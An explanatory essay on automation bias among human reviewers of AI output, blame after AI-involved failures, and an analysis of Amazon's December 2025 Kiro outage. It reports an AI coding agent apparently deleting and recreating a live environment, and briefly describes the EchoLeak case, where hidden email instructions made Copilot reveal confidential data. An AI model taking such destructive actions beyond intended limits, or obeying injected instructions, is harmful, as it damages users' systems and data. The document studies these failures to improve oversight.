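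The fall was probably steeper among physicians who read a wrong recommendation. Half the cases in the altered set still came with sound advice, and only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. But it shows that physicians still accept wrong advice after 20 hours of training, which should worry any committee that responds to a missed error with a refresher course.

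In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what leads doctors to accept an AI's answer over their own. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them next to its answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

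In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. Physicians thus abandoned their correct answers more often when they found a source convincing, even though citations are supposed to help readers catch mistakes. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing and unconvincing sources at random, so physicians may have been less sure of their answers on the questions where CORA's sources looked convincing.

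CORA's users wrote down an answer before they saw the machine's, and so did the participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, who interpreted medical images. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by only 4.8 points after wrong feedback, or 9.6 points among students. Committing to an answer first may protect people from machine errors, although the tasks in these experiments differ too much to be sure. A reviewer who clears a queue of AI drafts rarely does this. The hospital pharmacist, for example, saw 308 milligrams on the screen before working out any dose.

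Inexperience seems to make people more vulnerable to software errors in image reading generally. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, showed nine radiologists brain scans on which software had sometimes marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that were not there. The false findings swayed the inexperienced readers most. Reviewers also cannot rely on feeling unsure when something is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software suggested it and 40.0% when the software was wrong. They felt slightly more confident with the software switched on, but their confidence did not vary with whether the software was right.

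All these participants were making a diagnosis with a machine's help, but a human reviewer often has the narrower job of checking finished output and stopping whatever is wrong. Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that job. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and asked them to edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with them, which puts the catch rate at roughly 25% to 35%.

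AI assistance can still make care safer overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. In 477 of them, the pathologist had been wrong without the AI and was right with it. Accuracy got worse in only 32, and in 12 of those the pathologist had clearly adopted the AI's mistake. These figures are compatible with the bleaker ones because they cover every diagnosis, including the many in which the AI was presumably right, so they are little help in judging what a pathologist does when the AI is wrong. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs the overall figures, but an investigator looking into an error the tool has already made needs to know how often reviewers catch its errors.

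Laboratory catch rates do not transfer directly to a workplace. The advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms, 22% of Biro's drafts and half of the altered set in Pakistan, whereas a tool in daily use may be wrong once in a hundred outputs. People watch a machine less closely the more reliable it is, according to research that the NTSB reviewed after the Tempe crash, so reviewers at work may catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did. They may also catch a larger share, because participants in a simulation know that no patient will suffer, and they cannot telephone the ward or ask a colleague.

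### What one reviewer misses in a week

Simple arithmetic shows what even a good catch rate means in practice. Suppose a reviewer checks 400 AI outputs a day, 1% of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches each error with probability 0.85. That is far better than Biro's physicians managed, and in an eight-hour day it allows 72 seconds per output. A five-day week brings 2,000 outputs and 20 errors, and the reviewer misses 3 of them on average. To get through the week without a miss, the reviewer has to catch all 20. The chance of that is 0.85 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 4%, so the chance of at least one miss is

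1 − 0.85^20 ≈ 0.96.

The formula assumes that all errors are equally hard to catch and that one miss does not make another more likely. If some errors are harder to catch than others and the average stays at 0.85, a week without a miss becomes even rarer. If misses bunch together on days when the reviewer is tired, more weeks will pass without one, but other weeks will have more misses. In either case, the average remains three misses a week, or about 150 in a working year of 50 weeks.

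At these rates, the substitution test can mislead. Suppose one of the three missed errors injures somebody, and a committee asks whether an equally competent colleague would have caught it. If the error was of ordinary difficulty, the answer is probably yes, since a colleague would catch it 85% of the time. The committee may then conclude that the reviewer fell below the department's standard, even though every colleague also misses about three errors a week, though not the same ones. A simulation that gives a dozen reviewers only the draft that led to the injury would be misleading in the same way. The committee would learn more by planting many errors in a long queue and comparing the reviewer's overall catch rate with everyone else's.

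The same arithmetic shows how much each remedy could achieve.

| Arrangement | Errors missed per week | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 85% | 3 | 96% |
| A replacement who catches 90% | 2 | 88% |
| A second reviewer who also catches 85%, with independent misses | 0.45 | 37% |
| A second reviewer who misses two-thirds of what the first missed | 2 | 88% |
| The original reviewer, with a tool that errs 0.1% of the time | 0.3 | 28% |

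Dismissing the reviewer and hiring someone equally good would not change the figures in the table. The successor would have to catch 96.6% of errors to have even a 50% chance of a week without a miss. Retraining may not get anyone near that rate. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which scientific peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little.

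A second reviewer looks much more promising, and Amazon chose peer review as one remedy after an outage in December 2025. The benefit depends on how often both reviewers miss the same errors. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error with probability 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, and fewer than one error a week gets through. But two pharmacists who look at the same screen, with the child's weight on another tab, will tend to miss the same overdose. If the second reviewer misses two-thirds of what the first one missed, 10% of errors still get through, and the company has doubled its staff to do no better than a single reviewer who misses 10%. Each reviewer may also check less carefully, expecting the other to catch what they miss.

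Adding AI reviewers helps less when they make the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also cites a panel of nine AI judges that shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes. More varied reviewers can do better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms. These would also increase when several systems review the same paper, and someone would have to sort through them.

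All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper and left nothing on the page that looked wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes tests of AI judges on doctors' notes from which researchers had removed a fact. A judge that gave each note a single score ranked the incomplete note below the complete one about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Giving the judge a list of facts to look for raised this to 63%, and requiring it to answer "present" or "absent" for each fact separately raised it to 79%.

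People may not respond the same way, but the gain came from changing the task, and employers can change it for human reviewers too. A hospital could have the pharmacist confirm the weight, its unit and the dose per kilogram one at a time before the "approve" button appears. It could also insist on a tool that makes fewer mistakes. In the example, cutting the tool's error rate to a tenth reduces misses more than adding an independent second reviewer does, without requiring anyone to be more vigilant.

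### Fumble bias

Even with a better tool, a reviewer will eventually miss an error that hurts someone. According to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, the reviewer will take the blame, but her evidence came from famous accidents. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Joseph Avery tested the idea on people with no stake in the outcome. Avery gave 30 jury-eligible Americans 16 short reports of accidents in a partly self-driving car. In every report, the car's AI told the driver to take over before the accident. The reports differed in how much the driver had practiced recently, how difficult the situation was, and how long the driver had held the wheel.

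Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI". The average was 12.5, about 2.5 standard deviations below an even split at 50, and every one of the 16 reports averaged below 28. In two more groups of 30, Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers or the company that built it. The averages were similar, at 12.5 and 15.4. Avery uses the term "fumble bias" for people's tendency to put most of the fault on the person who received a task from a machine when harm follows.

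Avery also asked 35 people separate questions about fault, cause, blame and legal liability. Their answers did not differ significantly between the questions, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a group that small. If people do treat these ideas as the same, a safety board that ranks causes but declines to assign blame will have trouble conveying the distinction, as NHPR's account of the Tempe findings suggests.

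The driving experiment does not establish a bias on its own, because the human was driving at the moment of every accident. In some of the reports, the driver had been driving for half an hour or more. A participant who blames that driver may just be applying the ordinary rule that drivers are responsible for their driving. Testing whether the machine matters requires a comparison with the same story in which a person replaces the machine.

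Avery's next experiment made that comparison. Its 130 participants read about a judge who followed a recommendation and set bail at $40,000 for a Black defendant, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant could not pay and spent a significant time in jail before the charges were dismissed, and auditors later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI and half that it came from a human expert, with the text otherwise the same. On average, participants put more blame on the judge who had followed the AI. On a scale where 0 meant the judge was definitely at fault, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the expert.

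The difference of 9 points, or 0.41 standard deviations, is the best available estimate of how much more people blame someone for acting on a machine's advice than on a colleague's. It is much smaller than the 37-point gap between the driving result and an even split, so most of that gap may reflect the driver's control of the car. The 9-point difference comes from one story and 130 people, so the experiment needs to be repeated.

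Avery's explanation is that people doubt whether a machine can do wrong in a moral sense, so they assign more of the fault to the human. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity for the task at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and the parties they rated higher also tended to receive more fault. This correlation fits the explanation but does not prove it, since a judge and an AI differ in many other ways, including their legal duties. Participants also read in the story that the judge was ultimately responsible and had to review each case.

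In a final experiment with 80 people, Avery added a passage on research showing that people perform badly when a machine hands over to them. The average rose from 38.3 to 49.4, close to an even split. The passage said plainly that handoffs set people up to fail, so some participants may have given the answer it suggested. Still, the result suggests that investigators could change how readers judge a reviewer's mistake by describing the working conditions first.

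### Surveys that blame the leaders

Several surveys in 2026 found that respondents blamed people further up the organisation. TRADESAFE, an American supplier of workplace safety equipment, polled 514 workers in manufacturing, construction, logistics and similar trades. As Tilo reports in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026), each worker read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. The survey randomly attributed the procedure to a human author, an AI whose draft somebody had checked, or an AI whose draft nobody had checked. When an unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 56% blamed the company's leaders or its safety department, while only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document.

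Blame on leaders and the safety department fell 17 points, to 39%, when somebody had reviewed the AI draft. Tilo does not say who was blamed instead, but the reviewer is an obvious candidate. In the same poll, 74% of company leaders said someone independently reviews AI-drafted safety documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. The respondents may work for different companies, so some of that gap could reflect real differences in practice. If it does not, many leaders are relying on a check that their own safety staff do not see happening.

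In surveys, executives place accountability higher still. In a poll by the communications company 8x8, 52% of technology leaders held the chief information officer accountable for AI agents' errors, even when someone else controlled the agents (Kervin, 2026, *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong*). *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) found that answers across studies ranged from the chief technology officer to the vendor and the board. Managers find it unclear who is responsible, according to *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026), an article on a Wharton business school study.

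These results contradict Avery's less than they seem to. Avery's driver had the wheel and the judge signed the order, so each had a clear last chance to prevent the harm. Nobody had that role in TRADESAFE's unreviewed case, so blame naturally fell on the people who had failed to create it. The choice of answers also matters, but it can't fully explain the difference, because Avery's participants still blamed the driver when the alternative was the company. The executive surveys differ because they asked who should answer for AI errors as part of a job, before anyone had been hurt and without a particular person's mistake to consider.

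The studies also differed in whom respondents judged. Factory workers were judging the sort of people who manage them, while Avery's participants were judging a stranger. Each study changed several of these factors at once, so nobody can yet say how much each one matters. An experiment could settle part of this by giving all participants the same story and the same list of people to blame, and varying only whether a human reviewer had approved the output.

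Blaming an executive does not guarantee a better investigation either. In a survey by IBM (2026), two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said that others held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Elish described the same mismatch between blame and control in the cockpit. An inquiry that ends with the chief information officer reaches a few levels higher on an AcciMap but may still miss the decision that mattered, such as a supplier's choice to hide a weight behind a tab.

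### Blame as a clue to what failed

Even if blame depends so much on how an incident is told, Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that investigators should study it. They focus on blame that people direct at the AI itself, which scholars usually dismiss as scapegoating because it lets designers and executives off. Killoran and Park agree that a machine cannot bear responsibility, but they think that what people say when they blame one can show where the wider system of users, designers and institutions broke down.

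Families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth Group in 2023. They allege that its algorithm, nH Predict, denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew 90% of the algorithm's denials were wrong but expected few patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Even if that is true, an investigator would want to know how often those reviewers overruled the tool and how long they had for each case.

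Killoran and Park sort blame into three kinds. "Ignorance" covers complaints such as "I don't know how it works", and points to a system that its makers or operators have not explained. "Diminished control" covers complaints such as "I couldn't change what it decided", and suggests that the design took authority away from people who needed it. "Condemnation" is the judgement that the system crossed a moral line, and points to the rules under which it was built and deployed.

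Complaints about control are the most useful to an investigator because they can be checked. If a nurse says the software would not accept a correction, the investigator can try to enter one, then count how often staff have managed it in the past year. Confusion is a vaguer clue because it may mean that the system is opaque or that nobody told this person how it worked. Condemnation shows that people are angry, which an investigator usually knows already, but it can also reveal that the public never accepted a trade-off the company took for granted.

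The article is an opinion piece and does not test whether any of these complaints matches what an investigation later finds. There are good reasons to doubt a close match, because blame can change when the failure itself does not. Lea and colleagues got harsher judgements of staff by changing only the harm to the patient, and Avery shifted blame by about 11 points by adding one passage. The proposal also works badly where the public blames a person. After the Tempe crash, an investigator who treated blame as a guide to the failure would have focused on the driver, whom everyone had already identified.

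Public blame can therefore help an investigator decide what to ask, but it is poor evidence of the answer. To test whether it predicts the contributing factors that investigators name, researchers could sort the complaints about a set of AI incidents before the official findings appear, then compare them with those findings.

### From vignettes to trained investigators

Avery's experiments and the TRADESAFE scenario both use vignettes, short invented stories that participants judge in a few minutes. Real jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and debate the case before they decide. Trained investigators have logs, interviews, colleagues and sometimes a year or more to work. Any of these differences might weaken fumble bias. They might also strengthen it, because a long investigation produces a lot of detail about the person whose actions were easiest to record.

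The little evidence on experts comes from Lea and colleagues, who found that patient-safety experts were more lenient than other people but still showed outcome bias. Their study did not involve AI, and participants read findings presented as those of someone else's completed investigation.

That last point is a limit of vignettes in general. A vignette supplies all the facts, so participants only have to divide the fault among the causes they are given, whereas an investigator has to find the causes first. The hospital's safety committee missed the hidden tab because it never looked at the screen, not because it weighed the tab against the pharmacist's click and gave it too little importance. A vignette cannot reproduce that mistake, because participants cannot choose whether to ask for the supplier's test records or the length of the queue.

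An experiment could test whether fumble bias affects the search for causes as well as the verdict. Researchers would give trained investigators a thin case file, let them request further documents one at a time, and record what they asked for and when they declared the inquiry finished. Half the investigators would read that the reviewer had approved a machine's draft, and the other half that the reviewer had approved a colleague's. The bias would be affecting the search if investigators in the machine group stopped sooner, or asked for the reviewer's training record before the tool's error rate.

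## Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, had an outage in part of China that took down a service customers use to track their spending. An AWS engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which can write code and run commands on live systems. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error".

People outside Amazon can judge this outage only from a few short company statements and the accounts of anonymous employees. Participants in a vignette study are given the facts of the case, but here the first step is to work out which facts are missing.

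### The two accounts

The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays their account that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources and settings a service runs on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

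In a rebuttal published on 20 February, Amazon acknowledged the outage but blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. AWS told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a job, such as permission to read logs or delete servers.

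The two sides disagree more about the cause than about the events. Amazon accepts that Kiro was in use, but according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it called AI's involvement a "coincidence" and the cause "user error, not AI error". It called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment.

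The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote in its rebuttal that the claim of a second event at AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. So a second event did happen, but its cause is still unclear.

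OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) omits most of this uncertainty. It is an AI-written entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry attributes the outage to a malfunction and describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized". According to Amazon, the engineer's role did authorise them, which was the problem. A reader who relied on the entry would look no further than the machine, just as a reader of "user error" would look no further than the engineer. If the employees' account is right, Kiro's use led to the outage, which makes it an AI incident even if nothing in Kiro malfunctioned.

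### A framework for incidents with AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of such incidents into three groups.

System factors are part of the agent before anyone gives it a task. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used to train it, and its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. They also include the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that passes information to the AI model, runs the model's commands and may check them first.

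Contextual factors are specific to the task: how clearly the user described it, which tools the agent could use, and whether the information the agent found was accurate and safe.

Cognitive errors are faults in an agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or action. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code, fail to realise that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly, choose to build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or leave out error handling. The term "cognitive" classifies behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

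Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and system and contextual factors help produce them, so an investigator who uses the framework can't stop at "the AI made a mistake". That explanation could easily become as convenient a stop rule as "the pharmacist made a mistake".

The framework's worked example, EchoLeak, also shows how little an outsider can establish. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had let the instructions through, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

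The public record on Kiro has similar gaps.

| Item | Group | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's role allowed more than expected | Contextual (tools) | Known: Amazon says so |
| Kiro acted with the engineer's permissions | Contextual (tools) | Known: employees report it, and Amazon's explanation depends on it |
| No second person had to approve the change | No clear place | Known: employees report it, and Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards |
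| Amazon had a target for AI use | No clear place | Target known from press reports; effect on this engineer unknown |
| Kiro acted without asking the engineer first | System (scaffolding) or contextual | Unknown: Kiro asks by default, but users can configure it |
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Cognitive | Disputed: employees report it, while Amazon denies that AI was the cause |
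| The reason for that choice | Cognitive | Unknown |
| Weaknesses in Kiro's training, system prompt or safety checks | System | Unknown |
| The reason recovery took 13 hours | No clear place | Unknown |

### Permissions and approvals

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. This is convenient, but it removes an unwritten safeguard. An engineer with permission to delete a live service usually knows not to, while an agent with the same permission may lack that knowledge.

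"User error" is also an odd name for a misconfigured role. Amazon has not said who configured it. If an administrator gave a whole team the same role, the engineer used it but did not misconfigure it. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that somebody thought the role allowed less than it did. If that was the engineer, most colleagues would probably have used the role too, and by the substitution test the error would lie in how AWS grants permissions.

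Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. If so, one of three things probably happened: the engineer approved the deletion, perhaps after approving many harmless commands; the engineer had turned off these requests; or someone had turned them off for the whole team. The first resembles the pharmacist's click on "approve", and the best remedy may be a prompt that makes deletions stand out. The third is a management decision. The employee's statement that engineers let the agent work without intervention makes the first less likely, but Amazon has not settled the question.

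According to the Financial Times, the engineer also did not need a colleague's approval, which AWS would normally require for such a change. The newspaper's sources do not explain why the rule did not apply to work done through an agent. If nobody decided to exempt that work, AWS may have written the rule for people and never revised it when engineers began using agents.

### The adoption target

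Amazon was pressing its engineers to use these tools. A November 2025 memo, reported in The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), made Kiro the company's recommended AI development tool a few weeks before the outage. Two senior vice presidents signed it: Peter DeSantis of AWS and Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shops. Engadget reports that Amazon wanted 80% of developers to use AI every week and tracked adoption closely. 404 Media later found that Amazon had ranked employees by AI use on a leaderboard, which it had since closed. One employee admitted cheating to climb the ranking after managers complained of too little AI use.

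None of this shows that the engineer in December felt pressure to use Kiro, let alone to leave it unsupervised. A developer can meet a weekly target by asking an agent to write a test. But an investigator should ask why the engineer used an agent for this change, and whether colleagues were giving agents riskier work than they would have a year earlier.

Ezell and colleagues' framework does not prompt those questions. They mention that aviation investigators classify organisational influences and poor supervision as causes, but their own list of factors covers the agent, its task, its tools and its information. Neither a management target nor a missing human approval has an obvious place in that list. An investigator could use their framework for the agent and an AcciMap for the rest.

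### The agent's choice

If Kiro did choose to delete the environment, the choice could have been reasonable. Engineers often delete a test environment and rebuild it from a template, because that can be quicker and cleaner than repairing it. Quinn (2026) writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Kiro did this with CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building environments from templates, but gives no source.

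Any of the framework's four steps could have gone wrong. Kiro may have missed a sign that the environment was live. It may have detected the sign without connecting it to paying customers. It may have identified the risk and still chosen a rebuild over a smaller repair. Or the plan may have been sound for another environment, and Kiro ran it on the wrong one. A clearer label would help if Kiro missed the sign, but would do little if it chose the rebuild despite identifying the risk.

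Amazon has published nothing about Kiro as specific as engineer Alexey Grigorev's account of a similar accident. Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the agent unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev, who got the data back with help from AWS support, wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and execute the changes. Because he described the setup as well as his own lapse, other engineers know what to check.

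Kiro's choice might explain why Cost Explorer went down, but the 13 hours it stayed down need a separate explanation. If AWS could have rebuilt the service in ten minutes, few people would have noticed the deletion.

### Records an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues list the information that developers should keep for investigators. Applied to Kiro, the main items are:

- the engineer's instructions, everything Kiro read, its written reasoning, and each command with the time it ran
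- the exact versions of Kiro and its underlying model, their settings, and a log of recent changes to them
- the permissions Kiro had, how it obtained them, and any error messages it received
- the state of the environment before, during and after the deletion.

Kiro's written reasoning needs careful interpretation, since models do not always state what drives their output. An investigator who wanted to look beyond the engineer's mistake would also ask for records that the framework leaves out. The history of the role would show who created it and how many others held it. The number of approvals Kiro requested, and the number engineers refused, would show whether engineers had come to approve requests out of habit. Reports of near misses would show whether Kiro had tried to delete other live environments and been stopped. The recovery log would help explain why the outage lasted 13 hours.

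Some of these records may be held outside AWS, because Kiro relies largely on technology from Anthropic, according to The Star. Others may not be kept for long. At the time of the framework, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and the Financial Times published its report about nine weeks after the outage. Amazon has not said how long it keeps Kiro's logs.

With the logs and the right version of the agent, an investigator could also build a harmless copy of the environment, give Kiro the same task a hundred times, and count how often it deletes the environment. One deletion would suggest that the December choice was a rare lapse, while sixty would make "coincidence" hard to defend.

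### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon's best argument is that the permissions were the problem. With the same permissions, an engineer typing a command or a faulty script could also have deleted the environment. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion in each case. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands on live systems, with or without AI.

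But the argument shows only that other tools could have caused the outage, not that they were equally likely to. Somebody writes the commands in a script, so a colleague can read a deletion command before it runs. An engineer who types the command has at least thought of it. An agent can pick the command in the middle of a task without anyone having considered a deletion. Broad permissions existed on other days too, so they do not explain why a deletion happened that day.

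Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It did not say whether it had looked for such evidence or how it would count mistakes. Even at the same error rate, AI tools could lead to more outages by letting engineers make more changes. For example, if a group of engineers makes 1,000 changes to live systems a month, and one change in 50,000 wrongly deletes something important, they can expect one such deletion about every four years. If agents let them make 10,000 changes a month at the same error rate, they can expect one every five months.

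There is little outside evidence on the error rate. Nolan cites a CodeRabbit analysis of 470 proposed changes to open-source software, in which AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. CodeRabbit sells code review, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and the analysis covered faults in code rather than destructive commands.

A contributing factor also doesn't have to be unique to one technology. A phone can distract the driver of any car, but Uber's software still contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. If the employees' account is right, both the role and the agent's choice contributed to the outage, and Amazon's claim that the cause was "not AI" is stronger than its argument supports.

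Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs and a frequent critic of the company, thinks Amazon sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect its tool. He notes that AWS usually handles ordinary outages with a terse notice, and he could not recall it ever demanding that a newspaper correct a story about one. Amazon also sells AI agents to AWS customers, as GeekWire points out, so it has a commercial reason to keep Kiro out of the explanation. In that respect, the episode resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, though Amazon named no engineer and has reported no punishment. The commercial motive does not make Amazon's account false, and the company's remedies went beyond the engineer.

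### What peer review would and would not fix

AWS responded with what it called "numerous safeguards". The two it has described are staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with a simple user error, but a company that expects people to err should build in protection against it. Still, the new safeguards imply that the old arrangement was inadequate, which the label "user error" leaves out.

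Requiring a second reviewer closes a gap, because a colleague who saw "delete and recreate" next to the name of a live service would have had a good chance of stopping the change, whether an agent, a script or a person had proposed it. Human reviewers also catch faults that automated tests miss. Nolan cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which human reviewers rejected half of the AI coding solutions that had passed a prominent test.

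How much Amazon's version helps depends on details the company has not given. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. "Production access" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a reviewer approves each change, including any deletion, or only that a reviewer approves an engineer's request to log in to the live system, in which case the agent could still delete something an hour later.

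Review also relies on another person to catch the next failure, and that person may miss the same errors as the first if both see the same screen. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a tool that scans code for faults, so it benefits from an alarming result.

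Careful reviewers can miss errors too. David Loker of CodeRabbit described AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's system. He thought it might have passed a quick review, and it would have crashed the database. Reviewers need time to find such faults, and Quinn objects that Amazon's remedy relies on the sort of people it has been dismissing. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, although nobody outside the company knows how many of them belonged to people who reviewed changes.

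AWS could instead give agents their own role, without permission to delete live environments, or make the system refuse any such deletion until someone unlocks it. Either measure would work even when both engineers were tired, and hospital reviewers who rank corrective actions by strength would place both above training and review. Amazon's other safeguards may include a measure like these, but the company has not described them.

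### Blameless postmortems and Correction of Error

After an outage at a software company, the engineers involved usually write a postmortem, a document that sets out what happened, why, and what the company will change. In a blameless postmortem, they describe what each person did and knew at the time without asking who was at fault. As in aviation and healthcare, the reasoning is that people who expect punishment leave out details that others need.

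Amazon's version is the Correction of Error (COE) process, which the company says it has used for more than two decades. Teams review incidents together, whether or not customers noticed them, so that they can fix a weakness before it does more damage. On that description, a short outage of a minor service qualifies for a COE, and Amazon says it conducted one for this outage.

TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly. AWS publishes a full postmortem for only about one incident a year, by The Stack's count. The internal report may well explain who configured the role and why nobody had to approve the deletion, which would mean that AWS investigated much further than its public explanation of "user error" suggests. But if the report also attributes the outage to user error, the investigation stopped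 at the engineer.

Even a thorough postmortem is useful only if people read it. *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* describes a three-month study from late 2017 of how 12 engineers in one high-performing organisation used postmortems. Operations engineers used them to look for trends across incidents and update their documentation. Developers used them to draw up requirements for new features and check why colleagues had made earlier decisions. Security engineers used them to decide what to work on next.

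The documents also showed people where they had misunderstood their systems. In one case, a security engineer disabled some options in networking software that teams across the company used. Days later, another team released an update and caused an outage. The postmortem revealed that the security team had no record of which versions other teams were running, whereas a review that stopped at the nearest human would have blamed the engineer or the other team. The security team then began tracking versions and asking teams on old ones what kept them from upgrading.

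This is encouraging, but the researcher chose the organisation because it performed well, and did not measure whether it had fewer outages as a result. Most companies seem to use postmortems more narrowly. In an industry survey, 91% of respondents considered a list of fixes to be the core purpose of a postmortem. Broad findings about the organisation were among the least common elements in the postmortem templates that companies submitted. An engineer filling in such a template for the Kiro outage would have to provide a timeline and action items, but probably not describe the effect of an adoption target.

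Blamelessness can also be superficial. The article describes a typical meeting where somebody's job is to remind everyone that they are blameless, and "maybe they believe it". That is harder to believe when the company has publicly attributed the outage to its user, even if its internal document is completely fair.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Three months after the Kiro outage, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times. Reported internal documents describe two of them. NDTV says that during an outage on 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders, and that Amazon's AI tool Q had partly triggered the outage. The second incident, on 5 March, began when someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders.

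Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It added that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". Amazon didn't say which incident involved the AI tool. It was most likely the outage of 2 March, because that is the one the reported documents connect to Q. There is no good reason to attribute the much larger outage of 5 March to the wiki.

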